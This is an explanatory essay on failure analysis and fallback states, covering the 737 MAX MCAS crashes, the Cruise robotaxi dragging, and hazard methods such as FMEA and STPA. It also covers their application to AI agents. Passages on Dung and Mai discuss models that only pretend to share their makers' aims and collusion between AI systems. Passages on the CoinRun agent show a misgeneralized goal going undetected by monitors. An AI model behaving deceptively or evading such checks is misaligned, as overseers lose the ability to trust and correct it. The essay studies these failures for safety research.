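On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59.2 degrees more than the right sensor's. According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, the Ethiopian investigators concluded that the probable cause was repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS, triggered by this false reading. The NTSB disputed their account of the sensor failure, finding that the vane had broken off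 after hitting an object, most likely a bird.

The captain only partly corrected the first MCAS activation. After the second, the crew used the cutout switches, which stopped MCAS but left the stabilizer nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that someone had turned the switches back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

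The designers knew of a safe state for both aircraft, since a 737 MAX flies adequately without MCAS. The pilots could reach it by cutting power to the motor MCAS controlled, and MCAS could not prevent this. This was enough on the flight before the Lion Air crash, but the pilots of flight 302 did it late. Switching off a function does not undo what it has already done, so a safe state that is easy to reach in the first ten seconds may be hard to reach a minute later.

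The fault produced signals, but none pointed to MCAS. The cockpit should have displayed a message whenever the two vanes disagreed. Because of a software error, the message appeared only in aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20% of airlines had chosen and Lion Air had not. Boeing also rejected the idea of an MCAS indicator light, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. MCAS could still move the stabilizer as far and as fast as it could before the sensor failed.

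### One row of a worksheet

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers fill in a worksheet with one row for each failure mode and work forward from the failure to its effects. In fault tree analysis, a related method, they start from a bad outcome and trace back to the combinations of failures that could produce it.

The row for a vane that reads too high might look like this, turned on its side and filled in from the accident reports:

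| Worksheet column | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Part | Left angle-of-attack sensor |
| Function | Measures the angle of attack for the left flight control computer |
| Failure mode | Reads about 21 degrees too high |
| Possible causes | Wrong calibration, damage to the vane |
| Immediate effect | The computer in charge receives a false high angle |
| Effect on the next system | MCAS moves the stabilizer nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees, and again five seconds after each correction by the pilots |
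| Effect on the aircraft | The nose drops, the column gets heavier, and the pilots may lose control |
| How the crew can tell | Stick shaker, conflicting speeds and altitudes, moving trim wheel; in most aircraft, no message about the sensor |
| Existing protection | Trim switches and cutout switches; no comparison with the right sensor |
| Severity | Catastrophic if the pilots do not respond in time |

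Many industries then score each failure by how severe, frequent and hard to detect it is, and multiply the scores to decide which failures to deal with first.

No entry in this row requires a component to stop working. The same vane would also have a row for "sends no signal", which is probably the milder failure because a computer can recognize a missing value, whereas a reading 21 degrees too high may still be a possible angle. The worksheet treats both failures the same way, and an engineer who followed the false reading across the columns would find that it leads to the aircraft diving. KNKT's analysis likewise says that an FMEA could have identified the dependence on one sensor.

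### What Boeing's assessment got wrong

Boeing did not have to fill in such a row for MCAS, because of a decision at an earlier stage. Aircraft makers begin with a functional hazard assessment, which lists the ways each function could fail and rates each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. Only failures rated hazardous or catastrophic require an FMEA and a fault tree.

In late 2012, Boeing considered two ways MCAS might act when it should not. It might run to the limit of its authority, or run for three seconds like a jammed trim switch. Boeing tested both with pilots in a simulator and rated both as major in normal flight. Its engineers had therefore anticipated that MCAS might activate at the wrong time, but they underestimated the consequences.

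One reason is that the tests simulated the stabilizer's movement but not the sensor failure that could cause it. The pilots in the simulator saw the trim wheel turn and felt the column grow heavy, but they did not have a stick shaker rattling from take-off or instruments that disagreed about speed and altitude, as real crews would.

Boeing also considered repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single activation, assuming that pilots would trim away each movement. It kept the rating when it raised the low-speed limit to 2.5 degrees, arguing that the high-speed case was more severe and that the limit there had hardly changed. KNKT's report is inconsistent about how well Boeing tested the new low-speed limit. According to one chapter, pilots evaluated it in the simulator and rated it as minor, but according to another, the simulator never went to 2.5 degrees.

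The rating depended mainly on assumptions about how pilots would respond. Following guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize an unwanted movement and could override it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed they would immediately trim away the extra force and follow memorized procedures.

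On Lion Air 610, the captain pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first activation, but the stabilizer kept moving for ten seconds before he used the trim switches. KNKT points out that the pilots were reacting to the force on the column. They could not react to MCAS itself because neither the manuals nor their training had mentioned it. The failure also differed from the "runaway stabilizer" that pilots train for, in which the stabilizer moves continuously. MCAS stopped whenever they trimmed and started again five seconds later.

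The severity rating then determined whether one sensor was good enough. A major failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one up to once in 10 million. KNKT estimates that the sensors on the MAX failed about once in a million hours, which would meet the first limit but not the second. That estimate is based on a single failure in about 500,000 flight hours with two sensors per aircraft. Boeing's record for all 737s is a better basis, with 25 stick-shaker activations, mostly due to these sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours, or roughly one in 10 million. That rate is right at the stricter limit and a hundred times lower than the looser one. A small change in the assumed severity was therefore enough to remove the need for a second input. KNKT concludes that MCAS "was not a fail-safe design and did not include redundancy".

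The NTSB's seven recommendations of September 2019 address assumptions about pilots, not the sensor. The board asked the FAA to make manufacturers of the MAX and other airliners consider every alert that a failure might set off, and to develop ways of testing the manufacturers' assumptions about pilots. It also wanted cockpit systems that show the crew which action to take first. When the recommendations were announced, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described a gap between the assumptions used in certifying the MAX and what these crews had faced (NTSB, 2019).

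Boeing was already changing the software. Air101 (2019), an aviation blog, reports that an FAA official told Congress the new version of MCAS compares both sensors, cannot operate if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, and acts only once unless the problem is completely resolved. In both crashes the difference was far above that threshold. The FAA's (2021) summary of its review lists the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues.

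### Methods that do not expect a part to stop

Boeing's list of hazards is evidence that conventional analysis also covers failures in which a system does something unintended, not just those that reduce function. The list includes "uncommanded MCAS," which is an ordinary entry for such a list. The FMEA handbook that American and German carmakers share lists "unintended function" as a type of failure mode, alongside loss and degradation of function.

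The chemical industry looks for such failures more deliberately, using hazard and operability studies (HAZOP). A team goes through a plant and combines each intended flow or action with a set of guide words. If a pipe is meant to carry acid to a tank, "no" and "less" prompt the team to consider a blocked pipe, and "more" an overfilled tank. "Reverse" prompts them to consider whether the tank's contents could run back up the pipe, and "other than" whether something other than acid could arrive.

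If the makers of the rubbish robot had applied the guide word "other than" to "puts rubbish in the bin", they would have had to ask what else the robot might put there. Guide words only make sure that the question comes up, so somebody would still have had to think of coats as an answer.

Computer scientists have gone further and analysed parts that may fail in any way, although designers of reliable computers often assume that a failed machine just stops sending messages. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) considers faulty parts that can send false messages, and can send different messages to different recipients. Engineers now call this a Byzantine fault. The paper proves that if parts exchange unsigned messages, a system needs at least 3m + 1 parts to reach agreement when m are faulty.

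The case of three generals shows why. The commander orders the other two, A and B, either to attack or to retreat, and A and B then compare what they heard. Suppose A hears "attack" from the commander, but B reports hearing "retreat". The commander may be a traitor who gave two different orders, or the commander may be loyal and B may be lying. A receives the same messages in both cases, so no rule would let A work out which of them is the traitor. With a fourth general, A can follow the majority.

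The railway engineer assumes that a torn hose can do less than a sound one, but this proof places no limit on how clever a faulty general can be. It does limit the number of traitors, and none of its guarantees hold if more than m parts fail at once.

The car industry has a standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that occur when nothing has failed. It deals with the "safety of the intended functionality" and covers vehicles whose functions work as designed but are not good enough for some situation, as when an automatic brake mistakes a harmless metal plate for an obstacle. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. Under ISO 21448, developers are meant to look for the conditions that trigger such behaviour and to reduce the set of hazardous situations they do not yet know about. Goal misgeneralization fits the description in ISO 21448 well, and black bags full of coats are an example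 of what the standard calls a triggering condition.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method that starts from commands instead of parts. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a problem of control. The analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent. They draw the controllers, the things these control and the feedback they receive, and then ask of every command how it could be unsafe. There are four possibilities, which apply to the nose-down command of MCAS as follows:

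| Type of unsafe control action | The nose-down command |
| --- | --- |
| Not giving the command causes a hazard | The aircraft approaches a real stall and MCAS does nothing |
| Giving the command causes a hazard | The angle is normal, but the sensor reads high |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | MCAS acts again before the pilots have understood the first activation |
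| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The movement continues until the stabilizer is near its limit |

The analysts then ask why a controller might give the unsafe command. Often, according to Leveson, the controller's model of the situation is wrong. MCAS's model depended on one number from one vane. The pilots are controllers too, so the same questions apply to them. They might not use the cutout switches, or might use them too late, and the feedback they get might not show that they need to. The NTSB later found that Boeing's assessment lacked a similar analysis.

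The table is easy to fill in after two crashes and two investigations. It is unclear whether a team using STPA in 2012 would have rated repeated activation as dangerous, since Boeing's engineers discussed it and decided it was not. But the usual objection is wrong, because engineers have for decades had ways to describe a working part that does harm.

### Using these methods on AI

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied FMEA and STPA to text-to-image systems. It examined how the data is prepared, how the model is combined with other models, and how it is used. The analysis found technical hazards as well as social and ethical ones, which neither method was designed for. Many of the hazards came from interactions around the model, which the analysts could study even with little information about the model itself.

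*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Mylius took a published safety argument for a hypothetical AI agent working inside an AI company, derived a list of unsafe control actions, and traced how some of them might come about. He reports that the method can find causes that a less structured analysis may miss, and recommends it as a check on existing safety measures. This was an exercise on paper, so it provides no evidence about whether such an analysis prevents incidents.

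STPA has an advantage for AI systems because it starts from the commands a system can give, and an analyst can list those without knowing what goal the system has learned. A developer who rates an agent's errors as minor because a human supervisor will catch them is assuming, as Boeing did, that people will respond correctly under load. The developer can check this by testing whether supervisors catch the errors while alarms are going off.

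Filling in the entries is harder for a trained policy than it was for MCAS. Boeing's engineers had written the control law, so they knew its inputs, which included angle of attack, speed and flap position, and could ask what would happen if each one was wrong. Nobody writes such a law for a trained policy. The researchers who trained the CoinRun agent had to make a wall permeable to find out whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right.

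There are also more wrong goals that an AI agent could pursue. MCAS could only turn one stabilizer, at one speed, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, whatever went wrong with it. The guide word "other than" has no such limit when applied to an agent that writes code and sends messages. Listing actions instead of goals helps only when an analyst can recognize a harmful action by its form. Emailing a customer, for example, could be part of the agent's job or an act of fraud, depending on the email's content.

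### Two sensors, or two copies

Boeing's remedy for MCAS was to compare the readings of the two vanes and leave MCAS off when they disagree, so that the pilots fly without it. This doesn't require identifying which vane is right. The same idea looks attractive for AI, where a system could run two copies of a policy and stop if their outputs differ.

Redundancy protects a system to the extent that its channels fail independently. Engineers often express this with a number β, the share of one channel's failures that strike the other as well. If each of two channels fails with probability p, both fail with a probability of roughly

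P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Let p be one in a thousand. If the failures are independent, β is 0, and both channels fail together once in a million uses. If β is 0.1, they fail together about once in 10,000 uses. If β is 1, they fail together once in a thousand uses, so the second channel adds no protection.

A bird usually hits one vane, and a careless calibration affects one sensor, so β is small for the faults that started the two crashes. β is larger for ice, which in 2009 blocked several airspeed probes on Air France flight 447 at about the same time. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic.

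Two copies of a trained policy have the same parameters, so given the same input they produce the same output, apart from any randomness the designers add. For a wrong goal, β is therefore close to 1. Two copies of the CoinRun agent would both run past the coin, and comparing their outputs would show perfect agreement. The comparison can still catch a hardware error in one of the machines.

Backup systems that share a design can fail in the same way, a problem older than machine learning. The MAX has two flight control computers that contain the same control law. If both had received the false reading, both would have commanded the nose down, and comparing their commands would not have revealed the error. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket carried two identical units for measuring its motion, both running the same software. A number became too large for the space the programmers had given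 it. The backup unit shut itself down, the active unit did the same a fraction of a second later, and the rocket veered off course and broke up.

Writing the program twice helps less than one might hope. Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. Each program was reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

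Something similar may hold for separately trained policies. If the training levels do not distinguish between two goals and the learning method favours the wrong one, a second agent trained from scratch on the same levels may well learn that goal too. A designer who wants a lower β has to change what the second system learns from, or check the policy against something that is not learned, such as a fixed limit on the policy's actions.

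Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask the same question about AI safety techniques. Developers increasingly speak of "defence in depth", meaning several layers of protection, each meant to be enough on its own. Dung and Mai point out how much this depends on the layers failing independently. If ten techniques each fail one time in ten, they will all fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if their failures coincide.

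Dung and Mai compare seven techniques on seven failure modes. They define a failure mode as a condition under which a technique has a real chance of failing, which is broader than the term's meaning in FMEA. Three of the techniques are inexpensive and fit easily into current training. In the first, people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they prefer. In the second, an AI system does the rating, and in the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. According to Dung and Mai, these three techniques share five of the seven failure modes. One is that all three can fail as capability grows. People cannot reliably rate the answers of a system far more capable than they are, and the other two techniques can break down after a sudden jump that leaves the supervising system too weak to judge the new one. The other four are models that only pretend to share their makers'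 aims, harmful behaviour that spreads from narrow fine-tuning, tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, and dangerous generalization from alignment training.

Dung and Mai cite Langosco and colleagues for dangerous generalization, the entry closest to goal misgeneralization. They judge six of the seven techniques vulnerable to it. The exception is "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. It would probably be much less capable than its competitors for the foreseeable future.

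Dung and Mai see more promise in combining two techniques with different weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, developers find patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alter them. Debate could expose a model that is pretending, which representation engineering might miss, while representation engineering is less vulnerable to collusion between AI systems. Dung and Mai say the pair would prevent almost all the failure modes on their list. Based on their assessment of each technique, the exception is dangerous generalization.

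Dung and Mai base these judgements on argument, without experiments or measured correlations, and call their analysis exploratory. It is also inconsistent in places. For example, their table rates iterated amplification, in which a human splits a hard task into easier ones for AI systems, as safe from deception and collusion, but their text says it may be prone to both. They cover only techniques that shape the model, not monitoring or other outside controls. Their pessimism about shared failures therefore does not extend to protections like the cutout switches, which worked the same way whatever MCAS was computing.

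## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian while pulling over

The pilots of a 737 MAX could switch off MCAS and fly by hand. A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so its software has to detect that something is wrong, choose a safe state and get the car there. The industry calls this state a "minimal risk condition". The engineering society SAE defines it in J3016, its vocabulary for automated driving, as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Koopman (2024) warns in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name is misleading because the definition does not require the risk to be as low as possible.

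On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to reach a minimal risk condition.

The main evidence comes from two reports that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. After the state suspended Cruise's driverless permit and accused the company of not disclosing the dragging, the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told officials. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the technical causes. Cruise hired both firms and blacked out much of Exponent's analysis. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients also included GM. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

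### Nine seconds

The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled.

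Exponent reconstructed what followed from the robotaxi's own recordings:

| Time from robotaxi's contact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane; the car is 21.5 feet from the point of contact | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 s | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
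| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 s | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over, with the woman underneath | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 s | A check on the wheels triggers another stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car could have avoided the pedestrian. Exponent calculates that the software had to command the brakes at least 0.78 seconds before contact to avoid her, and she landed in the lane at that moment. It concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman takes the same figure as evidence that an immediate reaction would have been enough. He also objects that the car had earlier sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane. The software had predicted that she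 would be out of the way in time.

The second movement is less open to dispute. Exponent concedes that an alert human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### Choosing the wrong fallback

The car's programmed responses to a collision included an emergency stop, in which it halted and stayed where it was, and an "outermost lane stop", in which it pulled over, away from moving traffic. The software chose between them by estimating the severity of the collision, based partly on what the car had hit and which side of the car had been struck.

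According to Exponent, the software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person, so its failure to keep recognizing the woman as a pedestrian did not affect this choice. But it also misjudged her position. Just before the impact, the car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, classified the collision as a side impact, and chose to pull over.

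Even then the car might have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software looked for somewhere else to stop. Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. Avoiding either error would probably have kept the car from moving.

The car competently carried out a pull-over that Cruise had designed for a less serious collision. It moved off within a twentieth of a second, and Quinn Emanuel reports that it could have continued for up to 100 feet to find a place to stop. Cruise's fallback worked only if the software first interpreted the situation correctly, so a misinterpretation was enough to trigger the wrong response.

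This violates the third of the four conditions, that the system reaches its safe state without relying on the failed part. The tracking software had lost the pedestrian, and the car relied on that same software to locate her when choosing a fallback. Boeing's engineers also underestimated the severity of a failure, but they did so years before the crashes, whereas Cruise's car made its estimate on the road in under two seconds.

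There is no evidence that this was goal misgeneralization, in which the car would have learned a goal such as "clear the lane" in place of the intended one. The car's prediction system was a learned model, but the public evidence on the pull-over points to a wrong position, a wrong map and a rule that acted on both. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Koopman describes the problem as one of "functional insufficiencies", the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers. In the terms used here, it was redirected function, since the car could still steer and accelerate normally and dragged someone by doing so.

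### The check that stopped the car

The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the car's left side throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. A much simpler mechanism, based on wheel rotation, ended the dragging. Her body resisted the car's motion, so the left rear wheel turned by a different amount from the others. When the accumulated difference grew large enough, the car entered what Cruise called a "degraded state" and stopped.

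Cruise had five such states, which Exponent reproduces from the company's 2022 safety report. They are a good example of graceful degradation:

| State | Problem | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A harmless fault that needs servicing | Keep working for the rest of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under stricter limits if needed, and return for repair |
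| 3 | A fault that puts normal driving or the fallback at risk | Pull over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually to a stop on the backup system, while steering away from places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the current lane |

The car's responses get simpler as it loses abilities. In state 5, it no longer looks for a good place to stop. A car that had lost its main driving system altogether would therefore have done better here than one that could still pull over. Similarly, the more disabled agent lost less in the imitation game.

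The wheel check only had to detect a mismatch between the wheels, not identify a pedestrian. But it was slow to act, and the response was gentle. Exponent calls it an "immediate stop", while Koopman points out that the car's state prescribes a gradual one. The timings support Koopman. The car took 1.78 seconds to stop from 18.6 mph after the first impact, but 3 seconds from at most 7.7 mph with the woman underneath.

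### What the recall changed

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the collision detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes a defect that could make a car pull over when it should remain stationary, such as after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The notice does not explain how, so it is unclear whether the new software locates a person better or simply moves the car less often.

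The recall dealt only with what happens after a collision. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, was separately investigating whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise had driven a little over five million miles in total before the accident, so ordinary road testing would probably not have revealed the problem. A hazard analysis might have revealed it if someone had asked what would happen when the car pulled over with a person under it.

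Koopman proposes a stricter rule that after a collision the car should not move until its software has unambiguously located every pedestrian, including any who may be underneath the car. He also thinks the car should wait briefly for remote staff, who in this case connected while it was already pulling over.

Under Koopman's rule, missing information, such as a poor estimate of the woman's position, would keep the car still, just as lost pressure keeps a train's brakes on. In Cruise's design, the same poor estimate could lead to the milder response and let the car move.

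The rule would sometimes make cars block traffic unnecessarily. Stationary robotaxis had already blocked streets and got in the way of emergency crews in San Francisco, and Koopman suspects that criticism of this encouraged Cruise to make its cars move out of traffic quickly. But a car that waits half a minute usually causes only a delay, so it seems reasonable to accept many unnecessary waits to prevent one dragging.

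### When stopping does harm

The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, but stopping has caused failures in other systems. The clearest case is the first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, whose identical guidance units both failed and shut down, as their specification required. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, for which it makes sense to turn off the faulty unit and rely on the other, but this time the units failed together and neither was left working.

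The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds after its main engine ignited. The calculation that had overflowed served no purpose after lift-off. The inquiry board, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, suggested that the units could have kept supplying their best estimate of the rocket's orientation instead of shutting down. A rough estimate can also be dangerous, as the false reading on the 737 MAX was, but a rocket in flight cannot do without guidance.

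Waymo, another robotaxi company, had a less serious problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Many of its cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended service until the next day. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The power cut produced so many requests at once that some cars had to wait, which added to the congestion. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

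That is the company's version, and it emphasizes the junctions its cars did cross. But it does explain why a fallback that works for one car can fail for a fleet. A single car waiting at a junction is a nuisance, but other drivers can get around it. The power cut made many cars wait at once, on streets that emergency vehicles might have needed.

### The rules in 2026

Regulators can prescribe a particular fallback or set a standard for the whole system. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021 for cars that keep their lane on motorways, originally prescribed a fallback. If the driver did not take over when asked, the car had to slow to a halt in its lane with its hazard lights on.

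On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers will need audited safety management and evidence that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and must monitor its performance on the road. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Based on Exponent's finding about an alert driver, Cruise's pull-over would have failed that test.

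The term "minimal risk" may fall out of use. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists a draft amendment from May that replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in part of an annex. The new wording more accurately describes what a stop can achieve and avoids the overstatement that Koopman criticized. Another GlobalAutoRegs (2026) entry lists more changes to the fallback requirements before the June vote.

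WAM expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, quotes an official who expected January 2027. The forum put identical rules into two international agreements. The US and China take part only in the one that does not oblige countries to accept each other's approvals.

### When a safe state can be fixed in advance

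Stopping is safe for a train partly because signals keep the next train out of that stretch of track and the passengers can usually wait. Westinghouse could therefore choose stopping as the safe state without knowing why a pipe would break. On a road, the safety of a stop depends on what is behind the car, what is under it, and how many other cars have stopped. Designers can still choose a default in advance, but they cannot guarantee that it will be harmless.

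AI agents have the same difficulty with half-finished tasks. Read-only access, the fallback in *AGENTSAFE*, is safe for a clinical assistant that was only looking up records. But if the assistant was switching a patient between drugs, and had cancelled the old prescription but not yet entered the new one, read-only access would leave the patient with neither drug. Letting the assistant finish could be worse if it had picked the wrong replacement.

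Database engineers handle some cases of this kind by grouping related changes into a "transaction". If anything fails partway through, the database restores the earlier state. If the hospital treated switching drugs as a single transaction, the assistant could stop at any moment without leaving a gap. This works because someone knew beforehand which steps belong together and because the database can undo them, but it could not undo a step such as emailing the pharmacy.

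The designers of a general-purpose agent usually don't know what tasks its users will give it, so they cannot list the half-finished states those tasks might be left in or work out which are safe. They can reduce the problem by making the agent work on a copy or leave irreversible steps until last. The agent may have the best information about where stopping would do the least harm, but if it chooses the stopping point, the fallback depends on the same judgement that may have gone wrong, as it did in Cruise's car.

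## Agents that stop and ask for help in unfamiliar situations

Some researchers accept that an agent will have to judge for itself when to stop, and try to make that judgement more cautious. They design agents to stop or call for help when they meet an unfamiliar situation or are unsure what to do.

Benjamin Plaut, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, led or supervised much of the research described below. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, he argues for stopping to ask for help, using the example of a robot that has learned to make coffee on uncluttered worktops. One day a vase is in the way. Breaking it could be good, bad or neutral, and the robot's training is compatible with all three. Plaut thinks more varied training would help but could never cover everything, and that constant supervision would need too many people, who would often react too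 slowly. He therefore wants the robot to ask only when it is unsure, and to do nothing, or something known to be safe, until help arrives.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) defines "saferous" as safe while some condition E holds and dangerous otherwise. If E holds throughout training, the system may have learned either "safe" or "saferous". A mentor could resolve this ambiguity, but only if something prompts the system to ask when E stops holding.

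### A mentor for the CoinRun agent

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested asking for help with the CoinRun agent that runs to the right-hand wall instead of going for the coin. They trained an "expert" agent on levels with randomly placed coins to stand in for a human supervisor. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose its move for that one time step. Each experiment covered 1,000 levels.

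They compared seven ways of deciding when to ask. Five used the agent's output, which gives a probability for each possible move. The agent asked if, for example, the probability of its most likely move fell below a threshold, or if the probabilities were spread over many moves. The other two used Deep-SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns the tightest sphere around its training observations and scores each new observation by its distance from the centre. One version used the screen image, and the other used the agent's internal representation of it.

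Trinh and colleagues varied the thresholds for asking rather than set a fixed budget for help, because the cost of a supervisor's time differs so much between applications. They plotted the average reward against the share of time steps on which the agent asked. The agent earned more reward with any of the seven methods than without help, and with the five methods based on its own output, this was true even when it asked very rarely.

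Asking for help at random, with a fixed probability at each time step, did significantly better than the five methods based on the agent's output, and about as well as the two anomaly detectors. So the expert's help was useful, but the detectors were no better than chance at timing requests for it.

The timing of the requests helps explain this. With the methods based on its output, the agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin. It rarely asked when it met a coin in the middle of a level. An agent that has learned to run right has no reason to be unsure of its next move when a coin is nearby.

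Trinh and colleagues trained two more systems to choose between the agent's move and the expert's, to find out how much better the timing of requests could be. They trained both on the levels with moved coins, which a designer could not normally do because the conditions after deployment are not known in advance. Both systems did far better than asking at random. The one that received the screen image asked for help on 11.4% of time steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the agent's internal representation asked on 6.1% of time steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it, and it tended to ask near ledges, where the agent might otherwise jump over a coin.

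Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's representation does not include the coin at all. This fits an earlier finding by Langosco and colleagues that a coin made no discernible difference to their agent's estimate of future reward. That finding is not quite proof, because ledges were such a useful cue in these levels that the agent may have had little need to look for coins. But if the representation does omit the coin, a monitor that has access only to the agent's internals cannot detect that the coin has moved.

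### Why random asking worked

A follow-up by Czempin and colleagues, which Plaut summarizes, changed the rules so that the expert keeps control for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. It also used a different baseline, in which the agent decides at random at the start of each level whether to ask. The two best methods were MaxProb and Heuristic. With MaxProb, the agent asks when the probability of its most likely move falls below a threshold. With Heuristic, it asks with a fixed probability q at every time step, as in the 2024 random baseline. More elaborate methods, including Deep-SVDD, did not beat the new baseline.

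Plaut describes the reasoning behind Heuristic as asking for help after working on a task for a while without solving it. The rule contains no clock, but it has much the same effect as one. The probability that the agent has asked at least once by time step t is

1 − (1 − q)^t

If q, the chance of asking for help at each step, is 1%, the chance that the agent has asked at least once is about 40% after 50 steps and 95% after 300. A level ends when the agent gets the coin, so an agent that gets it quickly will often finish without asking. One that has run past the coin and is stuck at the wall will almost certainly ask before long. The new baseline, by contrast, uses as much help on levels the agent would have solved anyway as on levels it fails.

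The rule change may also explain why MaxProb did better than in 2024. If an agent asks for help only at the wall, a single move by the expert helps little, but an expert that keeps control can go back for the coin.

Plaut warns that Heuristic works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wrong goal were harmful, the request for help would often come too late. Heuristic also relies on the game continuing the level until the agent has the coin. A robot that throws out the family's coats would finish in a few minutes and treat the job as done, so no long failure would trigger a request.

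Plaut says all the methods were moderately successful at best. He suggests changing CoinRun so that the agent dies when it reaches the wrong goal, which would be a harder test. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a benchmark that tests, in a wider range of environments, when agents hand over control to experts they did not meet in training.

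### Networks that become cautious by themselves

Some evidence suggests that neural networks degrade gracefully even when nobody designed them to. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) found that as inputs move further from the training data, a network's predictions often converge to a constant. This constant tends to be close to the "optimal constant solution", the paper's term for the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input. The finding contrasts with the common view, also found in Dymond's survey, that neural networks often make confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs.

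For a network trained on equal numbers of pictures of ten animals, the optimal constant solution, meaning the best answer it could give without using the picture, is to give each animal a probability of 10%. That is a sensible answer to a picture that resembles none of them. A designer might use this effect by training a medical system so that its optimal constant solution is to refer the patient to a doctor.

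But the best action an agent can take without seeing its input is not always cautious. In CoinRun's training levels, an agent that couldn't see the screen would probably do best by moving and jumping to the right. The 2023 finding is about predictions and may not carry over to agents that learn from reward. If it did, a CoinRun agent in an unfamiliar level would fall back on moving right, which is the behaviour that makes it miss the coin.

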